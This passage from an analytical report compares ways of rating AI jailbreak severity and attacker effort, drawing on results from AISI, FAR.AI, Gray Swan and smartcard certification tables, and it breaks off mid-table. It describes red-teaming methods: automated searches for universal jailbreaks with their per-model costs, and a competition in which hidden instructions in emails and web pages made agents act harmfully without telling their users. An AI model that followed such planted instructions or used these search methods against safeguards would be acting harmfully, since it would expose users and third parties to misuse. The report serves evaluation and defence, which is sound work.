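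The baseline would also have decided the argument over Fable 5. If other public models could do everything in Amazon's demonstration, as Anthropic argued, the jailbreak had no capability gain and was CJS-0. If the jailbreak opened up the full abilities of Mythos, as some officials said, its capability gain was probably high. Both sides could have used the scale to see which test they needed to run. But Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of making its argument, and the scale lets that same argument end the scoring. An agency that disagreed with Anthropic in June would have good reason to want a say in setting the baseline.

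### How the two scales differ

Anthropic's use of "severity" covers attacker effort as well as the harm a jailbreak makes possible. Capability gain and breadth describe harm, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe effort. Discoverability roughly corresponds to identification in smartcard ratings, and ease of weaponization to exploitation, but smartcard attacks get more points for being harder, while jailbreaks get more for being easier.

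| | Attack potential, smartcard table | Cyber Jailbreak Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A high score means | The attack is hard | The jailbreak is serious |
| If the attack is easy to find | The score falls | The score rises |
| If the attack is easy to repeat | The score falls | The score rises |
| Harm | Not counted | Counted through capability gain and breadth |
| Inside knowledge, access and equipment | A separate score for each | No separate scores |
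| Sharing | Evaluators assume the attacker shares the script | Confidentiality can lower the score |
| Changes to a disputed score | The certification body can decide either way | Reviewers can only raise the level |

A report that included both numbers would need to label them carefully, because an attack potential score near 0 is bad news while CJS-0 is good news. A jailbreak that a teenager could find and repeat, for example, would score near 0 for attack potential.

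The scales also treat secrecy differently. ENISA's worst case assumes that instructions will spread. Anthropic's draft gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Read literally, this allows a 0 for an easily found technique if the reporter keeps it confidential. The draft also gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, so a simple jailbreak in a confidential report fits the descriptions of both scores.

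The Amazon finding, a relatively simple technique that Amazon took to the government rather than publishing, may have been such a case. One rater could give it the lowest score for discoverability and another the highest. ENISA's approach avoids this problem because the difficulty of finding an attack doesn't depend on who knows about it. Anthropic's approach captures the sudden increase in danger when a jailbreak leaks, which a scale for deciding how urgently to respond should reflect. Separate entries for how hard an attack is to find and who currently has it would serve both purposes.

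Anthropic's scale has no separate score for inside knowledge, so a reader can't tell from the level whether the tester had help from the developer. The level also doesn't show how many accounts or how much computing power an attacker would need. A rater could allow for these things when judging discoverability or ease of weaponization, but two raters might allow for them differently.

A single CJS level can hide as much as a single attack-potential total. A jailbreak that gives experts serious help but takes months to find could receive the same level as a public one that gives modest help. A developer might keep the first confidential while it works on a fix, but secrecy would be pointless for the second because it is already public. Publishing the four scores alongside the level would let readers see the difference.

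### CVSS and criticism of the draft

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher the easier it is to exploit and the more damage an attacker could do with it. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used CVSS as a common language for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, welcomed the comparison, arguing that developers will never eliminate jailbreaks, just as they have never eliminated software flaws, so they need an agreed way to decide which to deal with first.

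The newsletter's main warning is against relying on CVSS alone. A CVSS base score describes a flaw in isolation, so it doesn't show whether criminals are using the flaw or whether the vulnerable system is exposed to the internet. For years, US federal agencies used these scores as the main basis for repair deadlines. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that policy with a decision framework called SSVC, which considers more of the circumstances.

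Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same amount of risk with one-eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. Anthropic's scale has no comparable estimate. Discoverability measures how easily attackers could get a technique, not how likely they are to use it. Evidence of use would have to come largely from developers, who can monitor conversations on their own systems.

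Resilient Cyber also argues that the scale should reflect where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. This objection is sound when an attacker hijacks someone else's AI system, but weaker for the misuse Anthropic had in mind, where an ordinary user wants help attacking a third party. The harm then depends mainly on what the model can do and whom the user targets. The draft could meet the objection by stating that it rates only the second kind of misuse.

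Ownership of the scale is harder to settle. Resilient Cyber compares developers that maintain a jailbreak scale to software vendors that score their own flaws, and recommends that an independent body take over. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS also covers problems other than jailbreaks, such as tampering with training data, and had reached version 0.8 by July. The newsletter's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of the AIVSS project, so he has a stake in the recommendation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency also have representatives among the founding members, which could make merging the two systems easier.

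The newsletter warns that every developer and regulator could end up with a different scale. There is already some sign of this. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes a score from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is, but not on how hard the technique was to find. A jailbreak that unlocks many kinds of cyberattack on one company's model would score high on Anthropic's measure of breadth but low on 0DIN's measure of vendor impact.

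Anthropic's draft also covers only cyberattack, although developers worry at least as much about help with biological and chemical weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds a similar gap in how Anthropic receives reports from outside researchers. The company has an open but unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks and a closed programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than to the size of the risks. Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons of mass destruction, where even a description of the jailbreak's output could be dangerous, but a developer could restrict the details of a report and still publish its severity level.

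In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. An industry-wide proposal makes it less likely that each developer will invent its own scale, but the companies whose models it would rate are still writing it.

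## Measuring effort in hours, attempts and dollars

Attack potential and Anthropic's severity scale both require an estimate of how hard a jailbreak is to find. Testers usually give this estimate in hours of work, number of attempts or dollars. Each unit leaves out part of an attacker's effort, and the same model can look weak by one measure and strong by another.

### Hours

The UK AI Security Institute often reports its results as hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the domains developers defend most heavily.

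AISI measures how long a specialist works before an attack gets the model to comply with a high proportion of requests it should refuse. It doesn't say how high that proportion must be for this comparison. For other comparisons it uses a stricter test, in which the answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI also warns that compliance alone doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

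The two times cover different kinds of work. For the first model, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent. ENISA's cut-off rule would also exclude that time, and rightly, since any attacker could have used the public method that day. For the second model, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which explains part of the fortyfold difference.

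The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies widely with the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about how hard models are to jailbreak, Davies describes a model that took the AISI red team he leads about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A time for "the model" therefore means little unless the tester also names the type of request. Across developers, the time for their latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

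Measuring effort in hours doesn't account for the attackers' experience. Davies's team had spent two years attacking models by the time of the talk, and he says the team builds more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders make progress. An hour of its work in 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2024, so comparing the times may understate how much the safeguards improved. A beginner would need much longer than either figure.

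Automation makes an hour even harder to interpret. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts using a program to send a chatbot thousands of questions. An hour-long session like this could count as one hour of elapsed time, four hours of labour or thousands of attempts. Common Criteria counts the elapsed time and doesn't add points for using four people rather than one, unless they are experts in different fields.

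AISI's 2026 results are mostly about cyberattack. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's six-hour universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including longer agentic tasks. Success on every query is a clear criterion, although OpenAI chose the queries. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before the update.

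The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and took steps against them before release, but AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones.

The seven hours from the earlier comparison and the six hours for GPT-5.5 are not evidence that safeguards had stopped improving, because the first figure is for biology and the second is for cyberattack, which developers have generally defended less well. If cyber safeguards used to fail in minutes, as many outside biology did, six hours could be a large improvement.

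News reports often give little more than the time an attack took. Android Authority reported that Aim Intelligence, a South Korean startup, needed five minutes to get past the protections of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. How worrying that is depends on whether the team started from nothing or had spent weeks preparing a prompt.

### Attempts

Some developers' system cards give the share of attacks that succeed within a set number of attempts, often 1, 10 and 100. The count usually starts with the first message the tester sends, so it leaves out time spent designing the attack. Success normally means getting one harmful answer to one request, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

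If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance of a break in one attempt for 54 models. For requests for help with chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The formula extends these results to more attempts as follows.

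| Attempts | If *p* is 5.7% | If *p* is 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 44% | 13% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 76% |

The first model looks four times as easy to break at one attempt, but the two look fairly similar at a hundred. A developer that can choose the number of attempts, *k*, after seeing the results can make its model look better or worse compared with a rival's.

The larger problem is that attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 5 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 95 never do. The average chance is 5%, so the formula predicts that 40% of the requests will succeed within ten attempts. The true figure stays at 5%, however often the attacker tries. Using the average chance in the formula overestimates success whenever requests differ in difficulty, because repeated attempts are wasted on the hard ones.

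Data from FAR.AI show the same kind of clustering. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report sending 360 harmful requests to each of four models ten times, without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once. The formula extends that to about 125 requests after a hundred attempts. But all 15 were among the 180 technical requests that don't state a harmful purpose, and the model answered none of the 180 openly harmful ones. There is little reason to expect that with ninety more attempts it would answer a third of the whole set.

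The formula can also give too low an answer, because an attacker who learns from each refusal does better on later attempts. If the developer bans the attacker's account after the third attempt, the formula's answer for ten attempts is too high. Reliably measuring the success rate after a hundred attempts requires making a hundred attempts under realistic conditions.

Testers who don't repeat an attack can reach the wrong conclusion about it. Mindgard, a security company, reported a prompt that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Grok repeatedly refused when reporters tried it, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually work. Both accounts could be accurate, but readers can't judge how much effort the attack takes without a success rate or a number of attempts.

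Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. FAR.AI's researchers checked their automated graders on 100 responses from GPT-5.5, none of which was a real success, and the graders wrongly passed two. If a grader made such mistakes at random 2% of the time, a hundred attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success, even if no attack succeeded. People should therefore check reported successes by hand when *k* is large.

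An attempt has no fixed size either. Attempts in Anthropic's public competition took about 36 seconds each on average, while one run of the company's automated attacker could last 400 turns of conversation. An attack that works once in twenty attempts takes 12 minutes on average at 36 seconds per attempt, which is hardly an obstacle, but the same 5% success rate is a good defence if each attempt takes an afternoon.

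### Dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures effort as the cost of querying a model until a universal jailbreak is found. FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which a program can combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested every model on the same 1,500 combinations.

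Testing each candidate on all 360 requests would have taken more than two million queries across four models, so Timm and colleagues tested in three rounds. They scored five domains separately: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They tested the remaining candidates on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that worked on at least three quarters as universal.

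Automated graders counted an answer as a success if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. They agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 600 responses. They missed nearly a quarter of the real successes, so some candidates that fell just short of the three-quarters threshold may have been universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Average cost per jailbreak | Estimated cost of finding the first one in a domain |
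|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |

The average is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so it implies that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however. To estimate the cost of the first, Timm and colleagues imagine someone who takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker tests the survivors on 95 more requests and stops at the first one that proves universal. The expected cost is

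*c* × (8 + 95*s*) × *N*/*W* × *R*

where *c* is the average price of a query and *s* is the average chance that a candidate survives the first 8 requests. *N* is the number of candidates and *W* the number expected to pass both tests, so if one candidate in fifty would pass, the attacker works through fifty on average. *R* raises the estimate if the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, since a few distinct weaknesses are harder to find than many.

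The two calculations can rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for cyber, Grok's weakest domain, at $24. But on the estimate for a first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks resembled one another, which lowers the average cost without making the first easier to find.

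The launch announcement also overstates one result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain tested. In the technical paper, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak universal in at least one domain, and the search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

The estimates depend heavily on how efficiently the attacker searches. Without the first test on 8 requests, Grok's range rises to $719–$954 and Gemini's to $1,900–$6,200. FAR.AI calls safeguards weak if a jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that, so a less efficient search alone would move Gemini's cyber safeguards from moderate to strong. The models ranked the same in every variation the researchers tried, with Grok the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini next, which makes the ranking much more reliable than the dollar estimates.

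Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated cost. The imagined attacker has to test enough requests to distinguish a jailbreak at the threshold from one that is ten percentage points better. This takes 103 requests at a threshold of 75%, but by the same formula only about 25 at 90%. Fewer jailbreaks qualify at the higher threshold, which raises the cost, but by less than the shorter tests reduce it. A cost estimate from a study with a 90% threshold therefore can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's.

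The dollar figures cover fees for using the models, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* calls "API credits", but not wages or the cost of building the tools. FAR.AI says its figures assume an attacker who already has its toolkit, and that for anyone else they show relative difficulty rather than an actual price. Dollar figures also depend on what developers charge. If a company halved its prices, its model would cost half as much to jailbreak, even with the same safeguards.

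The $14,200 is a statistical estimate of the minimum this kind of search would probably cost if a universal jailbreak exists. It is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

It also doesn't show what a human expert would need. FAR.AI ran its candidates on GPT-5.5 too and found no universal jailbreak, though AISI had developed one in six hours. The New York Times reports that AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn up to about $195,000 a year, or roughly $100 an hour. At that rate, six hours of one person's time would cost about $600, not counting computing. The tests may have involved different versions of the safeguards. A simpler explanation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, as an expert's constantly do, because running them on this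 scale would have cost too much.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks vary in severity. His point about severity is fair, since FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would help an attacker. The researchers reply that jailbreaking reduces newer models' ability only slightly, and that the difference between 18 universal jailbreaks and none is too large for weaker answers to explain. Shah's objection doesn't affect the finding about effort, which is that a cheap, automated search got past Gemini's safeguards and failed against two competitors'.

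That finding is also the basis of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered form of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model may meet the standard and still be insecure, but failing it means the model lacks defences that competitors have described publicly and already use. The closest equivalent in Common Criteria is AVA_VAN.1, at which evaluators look only for publicly known weaknesses. Both are reasonable minimum requirements, since a developer has little excuse for leaving a product open to a published attack.

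### The results in certification time bands

Certification tables turn time into points, which should make results easier to compare. The tables can be used for AISI's times but not for FAR.AI's results, because FAR.AI's paper gives costs rather than times and a program can test many candidates at once.

| AISI's comparison | Times | Ratio | General table | Smartcard identification | Smartcard exploitation |
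|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models released six months apart | 10 minutes; over 7 hours | About 40 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Two types of request on one model | 10 minutes; 5 hours | 30 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Models from two developers | 30 minutes; 5 hours | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 3 |

The general table scores all of these times the same because each is under a day. The smartcard table gives one point for identification, the phase AISI mostly measured. It would add three points for exploitation only if repeating the jailbreak also took hours, and repeating a universal jailbreak usually takes far less time. A card needs 31 points for the highest rating, so one point makes very little difference.

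The bands also give the same weight to unequal differences in time. A jailbreak that takes 70 minutes scores one point more than one that takes 50 minutes, and 7 hours also scores only one point more than 10 minutes. A jailbreak that takes 23 hours scores the same as one that takes 70 minutes, though it takes about twenty times as long.

Factors other than time would also reflect some of the improvement. A proficient attacker, or even a layman, might have managed to exploit the public weakness in AISI's first model, while the second needed an expert to invent something new. On the smartcard table, moving from proficient to expert adds 3 points for identification, and moving from layman to expert adds 5. The full score could therefore rise by 4 to 6 points, mostly for skill.

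There is also a good argument that the time score should hardly change. Certification sorts products by the attackers they keep out, and an expert willing to spend ten minutes breaking a model's safeguards to get help with a biological weapon will almost certainly spend seven hours, so neither model would stop that person. The difference matters more for casual misuse, and for a developer or government checking whether safeguards are improving. A table designed for smartcard attacks that last weeks or months is not much use for measuring that improvement.

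### Finer and logarithmic bands

Dividing the first day into smaller bands, such as 15 minutes, an hour and four hours, would separate AISI's results. But the limits would be arbitrary, and small differences near them would still change the score.

A logarithmic scale adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in time. The smartcard table is already roughly logarithmic. Its identification scores rise from 0 to 6 between one hour and four months, or about one and a half points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a fortyfold increase would add between two and three points rather than one. Using the logarithm instead of bands would also remove the jumps, so scores for 50 and 70 minutes would differ by about a fifth of a point.

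The data may not support much precision, because luck plays a large part in any search. Suppose two equally good teams attack the same safeguards, and each is equally likely to find a jailbreak at any moment. The chance that one team takes at least *r* times as long as the other is 2/(1 + *r*). That is two-thirds for a twofold difference, 18% for tenfold and about 5% for fortyfold. Real searches are less random than this because experts try their best ideas first, but a twofold difference between two single tests is still weak evidence, and a tenfold difference could be luck. FAR.AI's averages for Grok and Gemini are less affected by luck, since they come from 63 and 18 successes.

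For a single test, then, bands much narrower than tenfold would mostly record chance. Testers could justify narrower bands by having several teams attack the same safeguards separately and reporting the median and range of their times. They should publish the hours in any case, because readers can convert hours to points but not the reverse.

Raters using a logarithmic scale must still decide how much weight to give time relative to skill, inside knowledge or equipment. If each tenfold increase in time added three points, AISI's fortyfold difference would be worth almost five points, about as much as the difference between a layman and an expert on the smartcard table. Whether that weighting is right is a matter of judgement, and the smartcard industry group made such judgements by trying its table on a large set of standard attacks. AI testers would need a comparable set of jailbreaks, which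 will be hard to share widely. FAR.AI, for example, offers the full details of its findings only on request, to government bodies, AI developers and established security researchers.

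## Rating skill and tools when attackers use AI

Certification tables score an attacker's skill and equipment separately from time, and AI agents make both harder to judge.

For smartcards, ENISA defines a layman as someone with no particular expertise. A proficient attacker has basic knowledge of the technology and can follow someone else's procedure, changing settings only where the instructions explain how. An expert knows the field deeply and can devise a new attack, carry out one from a newly published paper, or adapt a complex attack to a target with different defences. The "multiple experts" level applies to attacks that need experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and reverse engineering.

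Some procedures are exceptions because they are so hard to carry out that only an expert could follow them, however clear the instructions. An attack can also need an expert if learning to use the equipment takes more than reading the manual. But an attack that differs only slightly from a simple published procedure still counts as proficient.

A laboratory that has tested many similar smart cards may have its own unpublished procedures, which its staff can follow without much skill. ENISA tells evaluators to rate the attack by how hard it would be for an outsider. Under the same rule, a jailbreak that is routine for AISI's staff could still count as expert work.

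### Equipment and its price

ENISA's equipment levels depend mainly on what the equipment costs to buy.

| Level | Purchase price | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | A PC, a high-end graphics card (GPU), software for automated testing |
| Specialised | €10,000 to €200,000 | A high-end laser workstation, hundreds of PCs linked over the internet |
| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | A high-end scanning electron microscope, a workstation for reverse-engineering chips |

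ENISA warns that these prices are "not the cost of an attack". If an attacker can rent a €300,000 microscope for a day, evaluators can reconsider whether it is bespoke. An attacker who runs cheap equipment for a year may spend more on electricity and wages than on the equipment.

Software and online services count as equipment, so an attacker's use of an AI model would count too. Judged by price, a chatbot subscription is standard equipment. But Mythos 5 could count as bespoke while Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations, because ENISA also treats equipment as bespoke if its suppliers control who gets it. If a developer released a comparable model to the public, this kind of tool would immediately become standard, and an attack that depended on it would score 4 points lower for identification.

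FAR.AI's jailbreaking toolkit is harder to rate. Evaluators may count complex software written for an attack as bespoke equipment, and ENISA expects any attack that needs bespoke equipment to rate as at least moderate. That rule is sensible for a microscope, but if it were applied to FAR.AI's private toolkit, a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that cost $58 in queries would rate as at least moderate. If FAR.AI published the toolkit, it would count as standard equipment because anyone could download it.

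### Two kinds of skill

Misusing an AI model takes two kinds of skill. The attacker has to defeat the safeguards, and must also know enough about the harmful subject to ask for the right things and tell whether the answers are correct. If a report says only that "an expert" broke the safeguards, that person could be a virologist with little skill at jailbreaking or a skilled jailbreaker who can't tell a working protocol from nonsense.

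FAR.AI needed both red-teamers and subject specialists for its leaderboard. An experienced red-teamer chose some of the jailbreaks, and outside specialists in weapons and cyber security reviewed half of the harmful requests. Red-teamers, not subject specialists, checked the automated graders' decisions for Timm and colleagues.

The smartcard rules don't give a clear score for a jailbreak that needs both an expert red-teamer and an expert virologist. It would get 7 points for identification if jailbreaking and virology count as strictly different fields, and 5 if they don't.

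Ratings would be clearer if attack potential counted only skill at defeating safeguards and the severity rating covered subject knowledge, much as in Anthropic's draft scale. The separation would be imperfect because subject knowledge can reduce the need for a jailbreak. For example, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of FAR.AI's technical requests without a jailbreak, and writing such requests takes some knowledge.

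Software evaluators have a similar problem. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, is developing a way to rate software attacks. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) divides expertise into general skill at analysing software and experience with a particular type of product. For AI models, the equivalent would be general skill at jailbreaking and experience with one developer's safeguards.

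### Attacker levels in safety frameworks

Developers already sort attackers by skill in their safety frameworks, the policies that specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025. For biological and chemical weapons, several describe attackers as follows.

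| Developer | Less skilled attackers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Experts developing new threats |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled people, and medium-skilled people with, for example, a science or engineering education | People with PhD-level education in a related field |
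| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Well-resourced groups with high skill |
| Amazon | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | No separate level |

Organizations label attacker skill differently. OpenAI could class someone with a science degree as a novice, while Microsoft could class the same person as medium-skilled. ENISA would probably call this person proficient, so a rater who translated OpenAI's "novice" as ENISA's "layman" would score the attack 2 points too low. Google DeepMind classifies attackers by resources instead, using terms such as "low to medium resourced actors".

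All the levels in the table describe the ability to make weapons, not the ability to defeat safeguards. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help a novice build a weapon, and specialists then need seven hours to jailbreak it. This doesn't show that the safeguards would delay a novice for seven hours, or at all. A novice in biology may be excellent at jailbreaking, or may copy someone else's prompt.

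Some frameworks also use money and time to set thresholds. A model crosses the startup Magic's cyberattack threshold if a talented computer science undergraduate using it for three months, with $1 million to spend on computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. One of Meta's thresholds concerns models that could automate a break-in at a well-protected company for much less than criminals charge for the service.

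### How much skill matters

FAR.AI's tests give some idea of how much skill helps, because the red-teamer's 500 combinations can be compared with the 1,000 random ones. The table shows the number of jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random search | Expert-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 universal jailbreaks (6.3% of combinations) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
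| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per combination tried, the red-teamer did about 12 times as well as chance against Grok and 26 times as well against Gemini. The expert-guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

However, an attacker with the toolkit could make up for a lack of experience against Grok and Gemini with a few hundred dollars. Random search needed about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak of Grok and 56 for Gemini, at an average cost of $58 and $278 respectively. Success rates for the two methods also followed the same pattern across models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the red-teamer was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

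Neither method found anything against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't mean that skill is useless against strong safeguards. The red-teamer had to choose all the combinations in advance, spread them evenly over 23 basic techniques and use the same ones on every model. The comparison therefore left out adapting an attack to its target, which is a large part of what makes someone an expert by ENISA's definition.

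A single red-teamer also can't show how much attackers differ, so competitions are more useful for that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that the security company Gray Swan ran over three weeks with AISI and several AI developers. CAISI contributed to the analysis. Entrants placed instructions in emails, web pages or code that someone else's AI agent would read, to make it do something harmful without revealing this to its user. This differs from jailbreaking a model that the attacker is using directly. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

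The 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each, compared with fewer than 80 each for everyone else. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. This is probably true, but persistence may explain much of the effect. The top 50 accounted for about the same share of successes as of attempts. If these were the same 50 people, their attempts were about as likely to succeed as anyone else's.

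The attacks that worked most widely are better evidence of skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. Four different people each produced all the attacks in one of these groups. The largest group covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. If those four people had not entered, the other 460 entrants might have missed some of the most reusable attacks. The number of entrants is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly a competition tested a model.

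The skill an attack needs also depends on the target. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Practically none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this asymmetry. A red-team report could therefore list the models its testers have broken before, which would be more informative than their job titles or years of experience.

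Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists the most recent round as August 2026. Gray Swan could separate skill from persistence by following the same entrants from one round to the next.

### AI agents as attackers

Certification tables treat skill as something people have and equipment as something they use. An AI agent is a tool that does skilled work, and it can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An attacker who lacks expertise may therefore be able to make up for it by paying for computing time.

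Code-breaking provides an example. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and researchers measure progress by factoring numbers from a public list. Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that the record had stood since February 2020. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, broke it on 3 September 2026 by factoring an 862-bit number with GPUs and AI agents, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude and idle GPUs to factor an 896-bit number sixteen days later.

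Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time, which implies about 1,100 GPUs running throughout. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the security of RSA, describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break". Adapting a complex technique is still expert work by ENISA's definition. Weis had Claude's help, but he works at a leading AI company, so his record doesn't show that a layman could have done the same.

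Scoring the equipment would be no easier. A single high-end GPU is standard equipment, but 1,100 of them would cost far more than €200,000, which suggests a bespoke rating. However, the GPUs used here were idle machines, and other attackers could rent theirs. A rater could defend either 3 points for specialised equipment or 5 for bespoke.

AI agents can also help devise attacks. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on older 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper. The blog post *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* describes how a researcher gave Anthropic's Mythos model a short series of prompts, and about three days later the model had found an improved attack on AES encryption. Anthropic's researchers then spent hundreds of hours checking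 the result and preparing the paper.

Expertise was still necessary in that case, but mostly for checking. Factoring is different, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers. Jailbreaks fall between the two. An agent can search for one with little human help, because it is easy to see that a model has stopped refusing, but judging whether the model's answer is correct takes subject knowledge. Agents may therefore replace skilled jailbreakers sooner than they replace chemists or biologists. Models can supply some of the subject knowledge too, though. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to draft its technical requests and the checklists for grading the answers.

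Certification has only begun to deal with this. O'Donoghue's May 2026 slides list "Agentic AI (new topic)" under the time needed to find and exploit a software flaw, rather than under expertise or tools. That is reasonable for agents that help experts work faster, but it doesn't cover agents that let a layman do something they couldn't do before.

### Three ways to rate an AI-assisted attack

Suppose a layman has an AI agent attack a model's safeguards, and the agent finds a universal jailbreak after two days and €15,000 in usage fees. An expert working without AI would have needed three weeks, or about 120 hours. Both need only a few accounts and an ordinary computer, and neither needs inside knowledge. Raters using the smartcard table could rate the identification phase in three ways.

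| What the rater measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The human without AI | Time 3, expertise 5, equipment 1 | 9 points |
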